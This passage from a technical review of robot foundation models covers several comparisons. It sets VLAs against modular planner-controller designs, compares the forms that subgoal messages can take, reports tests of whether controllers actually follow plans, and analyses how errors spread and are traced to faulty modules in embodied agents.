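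Puthumanaillam and colleagues ran into a similar limit. They wanted their robot models to explain each action before taking it, but the models' built-in language components were less reliable at writing explanations than at using them. Robot training may not be the only reason, since the language component of π0.5 has only about 2 billion parameters, while the separate VLM they used to write the explanations has 35 billion.

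**Inspection.** If a network outputs only movements, an engineer who watches it pick up the wrong can doesn't know whether it misinterpreted the instruction, misidentified the can or misjudged a distance. A written subgoal may help reveal the cause, but only if it affects the movement.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning π0.5 with two existing kinds of text, short subtasks and longer descriptions of plans and objects. In both cases, the action expert's attention (the weight it gives to each part of its input) went mostly to the images and very little to the text. This is probably because the text can usually be predicted from the image and the instruction, so the model can imitate the demonstrations without using it. They acknowledge that attention is weak evidence of what causes a movement, but a more direct test on π0.5 gave a consistent result. When the model had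 trained only on accurate explanations, contradictory explanations for the same image changed its movements little. A larger model, with a language component of 8 billion parameters, did respond to the contradictions.

A robot may therefore log sensible subgoals without acting on them. To check, engineers can change the subgoal text, keep the image the same, and see whether the robot moves differently.

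### Comparisons with modular systems

Researchers compared learned and hand-built agents well before VLAs existed. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra et al., 2022) reviews 13 challenges from 2020 to 2022. In one of them, PointNav, an agent has at most 500 steps to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building. The 2019 winner combined classical and learned methods and scored 0.948 out of 1 on a measure that rewards both reaching the goal and taking a short route.

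In 2020 the PointNav organisers removed the position sensor and added noise to the agent's movements and remaining sensors. The best entry that year reached its goal 28% of the time, but the 2021 winner reached it 96% of the time, close to the 99% possible with perfect position sensing. With progress this fast, a ranking of designs from one year could easily be wrong the next. PointNav is a short task with a single goal, so success there is weak evidence about household chores with many stages. Another 2020 challenge allowed classical navigation programs, but the teams that reached deployment all used learned ones.

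Sui and colleagues set out to compare three newer designs: VLAs, pipelines in which a small vision model finds objects and separate software acts on the result, and systems in which a large multimodal language model interprets the scene and calls other programs as tools. They tested the designs on different tasks, although the paper describes the comparison as head-to-head. The VLAs had to move objects, while the other two had to identify an object in a photograph from an instruction. The scores therefore don't show whether a VLA does better than a pipeline at the same job.

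The photograph test does show how a narrow message between modules can hurt performance. In the pipeline, a language model read the instruction, generated possible names for the target, and passed them to the vision model GroundingDINO to locate it. The language model then chose among the resulting boxes without access to the picture. The pipeline struggled with indirect requests such as "I need a tool to tighten the screws". GPT-4.5, which received the picture itself, answered 94% of such requests correctly.

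The pipeline was limited by its vision model as well as by the narrow message. In a simpler object-naming test, the two versions of GroundingDINO averaged 41% and 37%, compared with 82% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GroundingDINO regularly mistook a screwdriver for a marker. A better vision model might have recovered much of the loss. The result favours giving the planner the image more than it favours end-to-end control, because a multimodal model that passes its choice to a separate controller is still part of a modular robot.

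### Mixed forms

Some designs keep joint training but add a slower level of decision. They differ mainly in how a correction can travel between the levels.

π0.5 writes its own subgoals as text, so a bad movement can't directly correct the choice of words. The network learns to choose subgoals by training on human labels and on sessions in which experts directed the robot step by step in words. These sessions made up only about 11% of the subgoal examples for mobile robots, but leaving them out made the robot significantly worse. Learning to move and learning to write subgoals still affect each other, because the two tasks share most of their weights. This may be why π0.5 did better with its own subgoals than with a human expert's, since it had learned to write and follow the same kind of phrase. Some of its subgoals were still poor, and the robot sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly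 while putting things away.

When Helix is trained, gradients pass back through the vector that links the slow and fast networks, so the slow network can learn to encode information that helps the fast one, such as the angle of a handle. However, a person can't replace the vector with a spoken instruction. In GR00T N1, freezing the language component preserves its knowledge of language during training on robot data, while the vision component and the action module still adapt to each other.

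π0.7 moves back towards separate parts. During a task it can receive subgoals from a second model with the same architecture, and images from a third model that show how the scene should look a little later from each camera. An image can show how the gripper should hold the fridge handle, which the words "open the fridge door" leave out. In training, Ai and colleagues randomly omit parts of this information, so the robot can also work without the images or take its subgoals from a person. In one case, a person talked the robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The team can then use such sessions to train the model that writes subgoals, so that the robot does the task without a coach.

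π0.7 restores the boundary between planner and controller that RT-2's engineers had removed. People can read the messages that cross it, and training on errors in the movements does not update the models that write the subgoals or generate the images. The controller is still a VLA. Ai and colleagues report that it folded a T-shirt with a type of robot for which they had no laundry data, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot.

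### Training a policy on reasons

ARC, the method of Puthumanaillam and colleagues, deals with the problem of ignored text by training a robot model on written reasons for its next action. The reasons come from existing recordings, so the method needs no new demonstrations. Gemini 2.5 Pro describes each recording and picks out important frames. For each frame, GPT-5.5 lists relevant facts, such as whether the gripper is open, and then writes a short paragraph. If the task is to put a marker in a pot, it might write that the marker is still on the table, that the robot needs a firm grip before lifting it, and that a sideways push could knock it over. The team labelled about 75,000 demonstrations with 1.2 million paragraphs in total.

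They then fine-tuned π0.5 to produce the demonstrated movement from the images, the instruction and the paragraph. To keep it from ignoring the paragraph, they replaced about 5% of the paragraphs with ones that contradicted the demonstration, such as an instruction not to grasp the marker. For these examples, the model pays a penalty of

max(0, 0.3 − d)²,

where d is the average distance between its movement and the demonstrated one, on a standardised scale. A movement at a distance of 0.1 costs 0.04, and one at 0.3 or more costs nothing. The model therefore learns to do something different when the text tells it to, without needing a demonstration of the alternative.

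On a real robot arm, π0.5 alone succeeded in 9.5% of attempts and π0.5 with ARC succeeded in 91.7%, according to the project page for *ARC*. The paper describes 28 tasks with three attempts each, and the percentages are consistent with 8 and 77 successes in 84 attempts, although the appendix lists only 27 tasks. Some tasks required the robot to work out what the instruction meant ("Put the second tallest object in the bowl") or leave something out ("Put all the fruits into the bowl except the orange"). Others required it to find a hidden object or carry out several steps, such as reversing a stack of blocks. The robot had no extra training on this hardware.

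A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but training alone doesn't explain it. While the robot works, a separate VLM, Qwen3.6-35B, takes the latest camera images and writes a new paragraph about once a second. The policy uses the most recent paragraph and sends commands at 15 Hz. The complete system has readable parts and runs at two speeds, and the VLM that writes the reasons receives no training from the robot's errors. The unmodified π0.5 had to identify the second-tallest object itself, while the ARC version got this from a much larger model. Hu and colleagues also found that a planner helped with indirect instructions, even without retraining the controller.

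The training still seems to matter. Puthumanaillam and colleagues found that other kinds of intermediate text gave only limited improvement, and that the robot benefited fully only when the text included both an action and the reason for it. Results were similar across several VLMs used to write the paragraphs. The gain therefore appears to come from combining a capable planner with a controller trained to use the planner's text.

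The gains in simulation were smaller. On the 120 tasks of RoboLab-120, π0.5's score rose from 28.0% to 45.3% with ordinary instructions. With vague instructions it rose from 15.2% to 45.1%, so the paragraphs made up for almost all of the missing detail. π0.5 gained 46.8 points on a simulated set of 50 reasoning tasks, which included most of the real robot's tasks, compared with 82.2 points on the real robot. Task length may explain part of the difference, since 24 of the 50 simulated tasks were long, compared with 6 of the 27 listed for the real robot.

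A controller that closely follows its text input also acts on mistakes in it. If the gripper hides an object from the camera, the VLM may wrongly treat a step as finished, and the robot will then start the next step. The original π0.5 would have been less affected by this error because its actions depended little on the text.

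## What passes between planner and controller

The robot model trained with ARC learned to act on written reasons, but subgoals can also take forms other than text. *Physical AI* compares skill names, programs, language, geometric targets and learned vectors, and finds a different use for each. For example, language makes correction easy, and geometric targets are easy to verify.

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put the mug behind the plate without touching the glass. This instruction specifies an object, a destination, and a restriction on the path between them. Many kinds of message can convey the object and the destination but not the restriction.

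### Sentences

A planner might divide the instruction into "pick up the mug" and "put the mug behind the plate, keeping clear of the glass". Anyone can read or correct these sentences, and a language model can write them without special training. But like "open the fridge door", they don't specify the grasp, and they also leave out how high to lift the mug and how far to stay from the glass. The meaning of "behind" also depends on the viewpoint.

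A controller can fail even when the planner gives it the correct subtask. In *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026), the planner keeps a written record of finished stages and passes one short subtask to a controller based on π0.5. In a simulated task of turning on a radio, this raised the success rate for picking up the radio from 10% to 30%, but for pressing its button only from 0% to 10%. The planner could identify the button press as the next step, but the instruction did not help the arm line up with the button or press it at the right moment.

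This controller doesn't receive the original instruction, so a planner that wrote only "put the mug behind the plate" would lose the restriction. *See Less, Specify More* (2026) avoids this by giving the controller both the original instruction and the subtask. It also rewrites coarse labels in robot datasets to be more specific, because a controller can learn to follow detailed sentences only if its demonstrations have detailed labels.

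### Programs and tool calls

A planner can also write a program. With invented function names, the program for the mug might be:

```
mug, plate, glass = find("mug"), find("plate"), find("glass")
grasp(mug)
place(mug, behind(plate, distance=0.10), avoid=glass)
```

Code can specify exact distances, repeat a failed grasp, or make one action depend on the result of another. Anyone who can program can read it. But the planner depends on the functions available. If `place` had no `avoid` option, the planner would have to work out a safe path itself.

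*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach. A language model without image input combined a few perception and control functions into a program, which then ran without revision (Shi, Yang and colleagues, *MAESTRO*, 2025). Later systems let the model see the results and rewrite its code.

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such systems depend on ready-made functions by testing 12 models on seven simulated tasks. In the easiest condition, the models could call functions that performed whole steps, such as a grasp. In the hardest, they had only basic functions, such as one for inverse kinematics, and no examples of their use. Success rose steadily as each function handled more of the task, but functions for whole steps also limited what the models could do. With only the basic functions, some models wrote their own backup methods for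 finding an object, which they could not have expressed using the functions for whole steps.

In the hardest condition, programs written by seven of the paper's authors succeeded 88.5% of the time, and no model matched this in a single attempt. The comparison favours the humans because they could debug their programs first. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Models improved when they could read error messages and try again. They did worse when given raw camera images as well, but a written description of what had changed in the scene helped. An agent that combined these descriptions with reusable functions and several candidate programs equalled or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks.

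When Fu and colleagues changed the instructions of familiar LIBERO tasks, the same agent did better than VLAs, succeeding about 16% of the time compared with less than 1% for π0.5. When they swapped the positions of objects instead, π0.5 did slightly better, at 25% compared with 20% for the agent. Code therefore made the robot more responsive to new instructions, although neither system was reliable.

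MAESTRO gives its planner a larger set of tools, including a program that plans paths around obstacles. With such a tool, the language model would not have to calculate any clearances in the mug task, provided that the robot's three-dimensional map included the glass.

On three tasks with a real robot arm, adding tools for perception, grasping and geometry barely changed the basic system's average progress, which went from 32.3% to 33.0%. Progress rose to 76.9% when Shi and colleagues also added what they call a harness, which bundles error-prone steps into single calls, explains when to use each tool, and checks results. The bundling and explanations alone gave 59.3%, while the checking and other run-time support alone gave 34.0%. These figures are imprecise because each task had only five trials, but they suggest that a planner benefits more from functions it can use correctly than from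 having many of them.

A tool can itself be a VLA. When MAESTRO could call π0.5 to clear a table, average progress rose from 89% to 94% and the task took less than half as long. π0.5 doesn't signal when it has finished, so a separate VLM checks the scene about twice a second and stops π0.5 when it is done.

Programs need few or no robot demonstrations. Fu and colleagues also trained a small language model by trial and error in simulation, which raised its success at stacking cubes with a real arm from 12% to 76%. They say the training carried over to the real arm because the programs call the same functions there as in simulation. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a coding agent refines its programs on the real robot, and the finished programs run without the agent.

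### Poses and paths

A planner can instead send the position the gripper should reach next. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *H-VLA*, use seven numbers for each arm,

k = (x, y, z, φ, θ, ψ, g),

which give the gripper's position, its rotation and whether it is open. They call this target a key-action. For the mug, the first key pose would put a closed gripper on the handle, and the second would put an open gripper behind the plate. A second model then produces the movements towards each pose.

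These poses need no human labels. A program takes the frame just after each time the gripper opens or closes, plus the last frame of the demonstration. But the gripper doesn't open or close while lifting the mug over the glass, so no key pose would mark that movement, and the controller would have to use its images to avoid the glass. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can miss important contact between gripper openings and closings.

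On a real two-armed robot, H-VLA succeeded in 93% of trials with objects in familiar positions, compared with 83% for the best of four other models fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. With objects in new positions, it succeeded in 83%, compared with 36% for the next best model. To find out where such gains came from, Peng and colleagues removed parts of the system one after another in simulation.

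| Version of H-VLA | Google robot, matched scenes | Google robot, varied scenes | WidowX robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91% | 84% | 81% |
| Without mixed pre-training and two-stage training | 85% | 81% | 74% |
| Also without camera-based coordinates | 68% | 59% | 68% |
| Also without key poses | 56% | 60% | 54% |

The key poses helped in two of the three settings. On the Google robot, measuring positions from the camera instead of the robot's base made a larger difference. The experiment doesn't show that the controller follows the poses at run time. Learning to predict them may have improved the rest of the model, much as training on examples of subgoals improved π0.5 even without a planning step.

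A path drawn on the camera image can show the route, which a single pose leaves out. The planner could draw a line around the glass, and a person could check it quickly. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares systems including HAMSTER, which uses such a path to guide a separate controller. But an image is flat, so a line that crosses the glass in the picture might pass over it, behind it or through it. 3D HAMSTER therefore adds a depth to each point. Software can extract training paths from existing recordings by tracking the gripper.

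Some systems use several forms in sequence. In *WayTrace* (2026), which guides robots through cities, a general-purpose planner sends language to an onboard model that predicts the path to follow.

### Learned vectors

A learned vector, like the one inside Helix, could encode the width of the gap beside the glass as well as the angle of the mug's handle, without subgoal labels. But people can't read these vectors, and a new planner would have to learn to produce ones that the controller can use. *Libra-VLA* (2026) replaces such vectors with coarse movements that people can interpret, which a second model refines.

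Researchers can sometimes recover information from a vector, such as an object's location. According to *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026), nobody had tested whether robot policies actually use the information recovered this way. *DIAL* (2026) found that simply adding a learned message to the controller's other inputs was not enough to connect the planner and controller well.

| Form | What it could express for the mug | What it tends to lose | Readable? | Data needed |
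|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The object, the destination and "keep clear of the glass" | Grasp, height and exact clearance | Yes | Demonstrations with detailed text labels |
| Program | Distances, conditions and a call to a path planner | Anything the functions can't do | Yes, for programmers | Few or no demonstrations, but well-made functions |
| Target pose | Where the gripper should be and how it should turn | The route past the glass | Yes, as numbers or a marker | Poses extracted from demonstrations |
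| Path on the image | A route around the glass | Depth, unless added | Yes | Gripper paths extracted from recordings |
| Learned vector | Potentially all of these | Nothing in principle, but its content is hard to check | No | Demonstrations for training both levels |

### Plans that controllers ignore

A controller may ignore even a precise and readable message, as Xie and colleagues showed with a system they built from π0.5. The system's planner writes a series of waypoints, each with a target arm position, a gripper state and a duration. The controller turns each waypoint into movements, but it also receives the camera images and the original instruction.

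Training may not teach the controller to use the waypoint, because the controller can often predict the demonstrated movement from its other inputs. The same was true of the written subgoals that π0.5 largely ignored.

To test for this, Xie and colleagues replaced each target position with the arm's current position and kept all other inputs the same. They compared the resulting change in the movements with the change caused by new random starting numbers, which the controller needs for flow matching:

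S = (typical change after altering the waypoint) / (typical change after altering the random numbers).

Erasing the target gave an S of only 0.6%. The controller was sensitive to other inputs, since swapping the main camera image gave 281% and swapping the instruction gave 158%. Erasing every target while the robot worked through the long LIBERO tasks left its success rate at 91.0%.

Feeding the target into every layer of the controller, the obvious remedy, made the robot far worse. The distance to the target is roughly the sum of the movements the controller is learning to predict. If the target is 12 cm away and the arm has six steps to reach it, moving 2 cm per step gives nearly the right answer without using the images. The controller learned this shortcut and could no longer correct its movements properly by sight. The robot succeeded in only 15% of trials.

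Their working remedy, normalised goal modulation, keeps the connection to every layer but makes the target less reliable during training. Random noise shifts the target, and in 15% of cases a blank replaces it, so the controller still has to use the images. A gate also limits when the target can enter through the new connection:

g(t) = (t − 0.2) / 0.3, limited to values between 0 and 1.

Here t is the amount of noise left in the movement the controller is refining. The gate is fully open while t is at least 0.5, half open at 0.35, and closed at 0.2 or below. The target therefore helps set the general direction, and the images guide the final adjustments.

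| Controller | Sensitivity to the target (S) | Response to images, compared with the original | Success on long tasks | Drop when targets are erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original connection | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0 points |
| Target fed into every layer | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 points |
| Normalised goal modulation | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

Average success across the four LIBERO sets rose from 95.85% to 98.45%. On a real two-armed robot, the new controller succeeded in 51 of 60 trials and the original in 46, a difference that could be due to chance. Xie and colleagues trained each version only once and tested the method only on this system.

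The improved controller still succeeded in almost 89% of the long tasks when every target meant staying in place, so it evidently still relied heavily on the images and the instruction. Relying on them works on LIBERO because the tests repeat tasks from training. Ignoring the plan would do more harm if the plan contained something new, such as a detour around a glass that no demonstration included.

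### Matching the text to the movement

In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) try to make subgoals and movements match more closely by changing the planner. Their system generates several written subgoals, each paired with the movement that follows. A separate model scores how well each subgoal describes its movement in that scene. The planner then learns to prefer the subgoal from the highest-scoring pair over the one from the lowest-scoring pair.

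Wulff and colleagues tested this on recordings of a robot arm pushing blocks. The average squared error of the movements was 0.045, against 0.046 for a planner trained only on human-written subgoals. With standard deviations of about 0.02, the two are indistinguishable. They present the result as comparable performance with less need for labels, although their planner had already trained on human-written subgoals before the new method began. They did not measure whether the robot completed its tasks.

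The controller had an error of 0.043 with the correct human-written subgoals, barely lower than with generated ones. It also received the image and the overall instruction, so it may have made little use of the subgoals, like the original controller in Xie and colleagues' test. Changing only the planner can't make the controller follow subgoals more closely, but it could make the robot's log describe its movements more accurately, which would be useful to a person working beside it.

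### Controllers that accept many kinds of command

Another approach is to train the controller on several forms of message and let the planner choose among them. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* uses whole tasks, subtasks, small motions such as "move left", gripper paths, points in the image, and combinations of these. All are text, with positions written as pixel coordinates. For the mug, a planner could send "grasp the object at [x, y]", then a path around the glass, then "open gripper".

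The training needed no new demonstrations. Existing vision models located the objects and tracked the gripper in recordings, and Gemini divided each recording into subtasks and restated them in every style. This turned 38,000 task labels into 206,000 subtasks and nearly 2 million commands. During training, a randomly chosen command replaced the usual label. The controller was not also given the overall task, so it could not rely on the task description instead of the command.

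To find out what the controller could do with good commands, the researchers had a person act as planner, changing the command at most once every two seconds. With every command style available, the person completed nearly all the tasks. Different styles suited different situations. Points and paths were best for unfamiliar objects, because they let the controller reach for something it couldn't identify. Small motions were best for instructions about spatial relations. Tasks and subtasks were reliable for familiar steps but weren't the best style in any category.

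A VLM can make similar choices. In one test, the robot kept reaching for a mushroom instead of a hammer. A planner limited to subtasks could recognise the mistake, but could only tell the robot to drop the mushroom and reach for the hammer again, which led to the same error. With all styles available, the planner told the arm to move right and up to the hammer's handle. On tasks with several steps, Gemini 3.0 did better when it could choose among the styles than when it could use only subtasks.

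### What a good message must do

A planner's message has to be expressive enough for the task and within the controller's ability, and the controller has to follow it. The experiments with steerable controllers offer a way to test the first requirement by having a capable person write the messages. If the person can't get the controller to move a mug around a glass with sentences but can with a path, the sentences weren't expressive enough.

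Even an expressive message may specify something the controller can't do. SayCan's success estimates guard against this for a fixed list of skills, but a planner that generates poses or vectors can produce unreachable targets. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested for this problem in a simulated pushing task that used vectors as subgoals. When the researchers replaced the planner's vectors with ones taken from later moments in real recordings, the controller succeeded 73.3% of the time. They concluded that the main weakness was the quality of the generated subgoals, not the controller's ability to follow good ones.

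Checking whether a controller follows the planner's message requires a test like that of Xie and colleagues, in which only the message changes. But a controller can also follow the message too closely, as theirs did when it made too little use of the images. In the mug example, the controller should take the planner's route around the glass but adjust its movements if the glass is a centimetre closer than the planner estimated.

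## Reliability: how errors spread and how they are found

Suppose a robot clears a mug from a table in five steps: it finds the mug, reaches for it, grasps it, carries it and puts it down. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the steps fail independently, the whole task succeeds with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

If a check after each step catches 80% of failures and allows one retry, the success rate of each step rises from 95% to 98.8%. The increase is the probability that the robot fails, the check catches the failure and the retry succeeds (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.038). All five steps then succeed about 94% of the time, so the overall failure rate falls from 23% to 6%.

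The general formula for one step is

s = p + (1 − p) · c · r,

where p is the chance of success at the first attempt, c is the share of failures that the check catches, and r is the chance that a retry works after the first attempt has failed. The calculation above sets r equal to p, as if a failure revealed nothing about the next attempt. It also assumes that a failed attempt leaves the scene unchanged and that the check never rejects a success.

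### Failures with a shared cause

A wrong belief can break the independence assumption. Suppose the perception module labels a carton of juice as milk. The planner chooses the milk shelf, the controller carries the carton there without error, and a checker that reads the same label confirms that the milk is in place. Even if something triggered a retry, the robot would put the juice back on the milk shelf.

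If such beliefs lower c to 0.4 and r to 0.5, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the whole task 82%. Most of the benefit of checking is lost, even though first attempts succeed as often as before.

An unchecked task can be more reliable when its steps fail from a shared cause. If each of five steps fails 5% of the time, the task succeeds 77% of the time when the failures are independent, but 95% of the time when a single wrong belief causes them all. A check that relies on the same belief can't raise that figure, so a useful check needs separate evidence, such as a new image from another angle.

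*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a planner that was highly reliable when it had an accurate description of the scene. However, the vision component sometimes missed small, low-contrast objects, such as a fork that blended into a tabletop. The description then lacked an object that the task required, and the later stages relied on that incomplete description.

### Scoring abilities alone and in a chain

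A single success rate gives no hint of where such an error began. In 2024, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, therefore scored four abilities of language models separately:

- Goal interpretation turns an instruction into formal conditions, such as "the chicken is on the plate".
- Subgoal decomposition lists the intermediate states on the way to the goal.
- Action sequencing lists the actions.
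- Transition modelling describes what each action requires and what it changes.

The tests covered 18 models on two sets of simulated household tasks, BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome. They used only text, without cameras or motors. In each test, the model supplied one ability, and existing data or conventional software supplied the rest.

The separate scores showed differences that an average would hide. On BEHAVIOR, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly better than o1-preview at interpreting goals (82.7% against 81.6%), but o1-preview wrote successful action sequences for 81% of tasks and Claude for 60%. GPT-4o left out a necessary step in 36% of its sequences, for example by taking something from a closed box without opening it. Asked to "serve a meal", every model put the chicken on the table instead of on a plate, probably because people say that food is on the table without mentioning the plate.

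One wrong action description could also cause an otherwise correct system to fail. The researchers replaced a single correct description with a model's version and had a conventional planning program try to solve the tasks. With the model's description of "plug in", the program solved only 9% of the affected tasks in two VirtualHome categories. The models' descriptions usually included the possibility that a device has a plug but omitted the alternative, a device with a switch.

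The team then chained two abilities on BEHAVIOR, so that the model had to plan from its own interpretation of the goal. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 47% to 42% at action sequencing and from 48% to 38% at subgoal decomposition. The share of plans that could run hardly changed, from 53% to 55% for action sequencing and from 55% to 52% for subgoal decomposition. A misread goal therefore tends to produce a plan that runs but reaches the wrong result, and checking whether each action ran would not reveal the mistake.

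In a separate experiment on retries, GPT-4o wrote successful action sequences for 65.2% of tasks on the first attempt. With up to three retries, each given an error message and the earlier attempts, it succeeded on 77.4%. If the attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded on 98.5% of tasks within four attempts (1 − 0.348⁴). The simulator detected every failure, so the shortfall came almost entirely from the retries. The model kept failing at the same tasks, even when the error message identified the action or goal that had gone wrong.

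Newer models have long since surpassed the ones in this study, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how often a current model misreads a goal.

### Finding the faulty module

Supporters of modular design often say that it makes faults easier to find, because an engineer can compare each message between modules with what was true at the time. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) automates this for navigation agents. It tests separately for errors in perception, memory, planning and decision, then identifies which caused the failure. One run can contain several, so the method attributes the failure to the earliest.

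*EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out laboratory experiments, uses a similar rule. It attributes a failed run to the first error that the agent does not correct and after which the run can no longer succeed. If a robot misreads a scale and later submits the wrong measurement, the misreading counts as the cause, even though the failure shows up in the submitted answer.

Rules like these are partly conventions. In the fork example, the vision component made the earliest error, but the run might still have succeeded if the planner had requested a closer look. Because perception comes first in every cycle, a rule that blames the earliest error may be too lenient on later modules that could have compensated for it but didn't.

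Reviewers can at least apply such categories consistently. For *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three people independently reviewed 30 failed runs of a mobile robot, using videos, the agent's history and the simulator's records. Their majority label matched the original one in 27 runs. Most disagreements involved closely related faults, such as a wrong placement and a failed grasp. However, agreement on a label doesn't prove that fixing the blamed part would have made the run succeed.

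Faults are harder to assign in loops, because a planner that repeats an order and a controller that keeps failing to carry it out can leave similar logs. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), which studies teams of language models without bodies, assigns fault based on how the planner responds to error signals. The planner is at fault if it keeps giving essentially the same command, and the executor is at fault if the planner tries sensible alternatives but the results are still abnormal.

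A program's log may not be enough to detect a robot's errors, since it can record a grasp as complete when the hand is empty. *HyCodePolicy* (2025) therefore combines the log with a VLM's judgement of the images from each subgoal. In *Fine-MFA* (2026), annotators record the source of an error separately from its later effects, with the evidence for both.

All these methods need intermediate records that a person or program can interpret, and a flat policy provides few. But a readable record can also mislead. For example, π0.5 generated sensible subgoals that had little influence on its actions. A fault can also lie between two modules that may each have worked as designed, as when CoELA's planner issued an instruction for Bob to do what he was already doing.

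### Blame assigned by untrained workers

Crowd workers can find faults in a modular agent without knowing how it works. In *Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction* (Sun, Carlson and colleagues, 2022), workers typed commands such as "dig a moat around the fort" to an agent in a world made of blocks. After each command, they answered a few questions about whether the agent had done the task, understood the command, and perceived the right objects. Their answers determined whether the example went to the language module or the vision module. Other workers then supplied the correct output, and the system automatically retrained and redeployed the module.

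When workers blamed the language module, they were right 89% of the time. But they marked only an estimated 43% of its errors, so the absence of a report was much weaker evidence that the module had worked correctly. Clearer instructions, required questions, a more familiar chat window and bonus payments together cut the cost of collecting each language error by 71%.

Over 22 rounds, the language module improved steadily on commands from the whole experiment. The vision module, which joined the process halfway through, also improved. People labelled the correct output for a module, so errors in the agent's behaviour could be used to train it even though a readable message separated the module from that behaviour. This answers one objection to modular design, that such training is impossible.

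Training the language module only on commands it had misunderstood caused unwanted feedback effects, so the team switched to labelling every command. The team then no longer needed workers to identify which module had failed in order to choose training examples for this one. The agent's movements were scripted, so nobody had to decide whether a learned controller was at fault.

### Replacing a module with a perfect one

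An engineer can also look for a bottleneck by improving one module and measuring the change. *OPEx* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2024) did this for an agent that follows household instructions in ALFRED, a simulated home. A vision system built a map, GPT-4 divided the instruction into subtasks, GPT-3.5 summarised the situation, and GPT-4 chose skills that hand-written code carried out.

| Version of OPEx | Success in unfamiliar rooms |
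|---|---|
| Complete system | 35.9% |
| Better vision models | 40.8% |
| Perfect depth and object outlines | 59.4% |
| Without the planner | 30.6% |
| Without the summaries | 37.8% |

Perfect perception raised the success rate by more than 23 percentage points, while removing the planner lowered it by only five. Removing the summaries raised it slightly, possibly because GPT-4 could already handle the unsummarised information. The paper concludes that perception and low-level action were the main bottlenecks.

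The evidence about action is weaker. About 13% of failures involved a failed interaction with an object and 10% involved a collision, but removing individual rules from the hand-written movement code changed success by less than two points. The success rate was 73% on a text-only version of the household tasks, which had no images or detailed movements. That version used a different set of tasks, so the comparison supports the general conclusion but does not separate the effect of action from that of perception.

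Labelling failures gave a lower estimate of the harm from poor perception than replacing the vision system did. The agent failed to find the target object in 27% of failed runs. Rescuing all of those runs would have raised success by about 17.5 points, six fewer than the measured gain from replacing the vision system. Accurate depth and outlines presumably prevented other failures too, such as collisions. More than a third of the failures were labelled "others", which gives engineers little help in deciding what to fix.

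Like the *Embodied Agent Interface*, *OPEx* describes the systems of its time. Its vision models date from 2023 or earlier, so a current agent could have a different bottleneck.

### AgentSpec's controlled swaps

*OPEx* changed one module at a time in a single system. In June 2026, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec*, went further by testing many combinations. Their agents run a fixed sequence:

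u = P(d, o)
m = M(h)
r = R(u, m)
r̂ = F(r)

Perception P turns the task description d and the observation o into a standard description of the situation, u. Memory M retrieves relevant information m from the history h. Reasoning R proposes a decision r, and reflection F may revise it before the agent acts. The interfaces are typed, so every module of one kind accepts and returns data in the same format, and a researcher can replace the memory module without rewriting the reasoning module.

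The team used four benchmarks. In DeliveryBench, the agent is a food courier who chooses orders and manages deadlines, energy and an e-scooter's battery, and the score is profit per simulated hour. ALFRED tests household tasks, MiniGrid tests navigation and simple puzzles on a grid, and RoboTHOR tests finding objects in realistic rooms. The team used only seven tasks from ALFRED and ten each from MiniGrid and RoboTHOR.

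Researchers tested GPT-5 mini on DeliveryBench with several combinations of memory and reasoning methods. The basic memory repeats recent steps in full, while MemoryBank also stores summaries and general lessons. Switching from the basic memory to MemoryBank raised hourly profit from $8.54 to $30.67 with ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action, and from $6.18 to $26.78 with Plan-and-Solve, which writes a plan first. The gains were smaller and less consistent with chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step before each action.

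The same change of memory had very different effects with other models.

| Model and reasoning method | Basic memory | MemoryBank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ReAct | 30.39 | 44.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ReAct | 31.53 | 22.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, ReAct | 18.57 | 34.70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, chain of thought | 25.62 | 41.71 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ReAct | 12.64 | 7.49 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, chain of thought | 12.62 | 19.48 |

For Qwen3.5-9B, MemoryBank lowered profit by about five dollars with one reasoning method and raised it by seven with the other. The averages come from only three runs, and Chen and colleagues warn that some individual results may reflect chance. An appendix to the paper also gives GPT-5 mini exactly the same profits as Qwen3.5-9B, which contradicts the main results and appears to be a copying error. Even so, the wide spread across models is hard to reconcile with MemoryBank having one fixed value.

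The best memory also depends on the task. Qwen3.5-27B earned its highest profit with chain of thought and MemoryBank, but it solved only two of the ten MiniGrid tasks with that combination, compared with five with the basic memory. Stored lessons may be of little use in short puzzles, and they then take up space in the prompt.

Two logs from DeliveryBench illustrate a possible reason why the format of an agent's memory matters. In one, the basic memory repeated the full instructions and a map with more than 50 places at every step. With four minutes left to deliver an order, the agent calculated that the ride to the restaurant would take 3.7 minutes and set off, ignoring the ride of almost four minutes from there to the customer. In the other log, the memory contained short summaries. The agent's scooter had 2% of its charge left, and the agent correctly worked out that it could recharge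 and still deliver within 16 minutes. The two situations differed, so comparing the logs doesn't test whether the memory format caused the different results.

### Memory added after training

Chen and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on DeliveryBench by reinforcement learning. One version used GRPO, which has the model make several attempts and reinforces those that earn more than the others. Another used SUPO, in which the model also summarised its history every eight actions and based its later decisions on the summary. They then connected each version to the same modules without further training.

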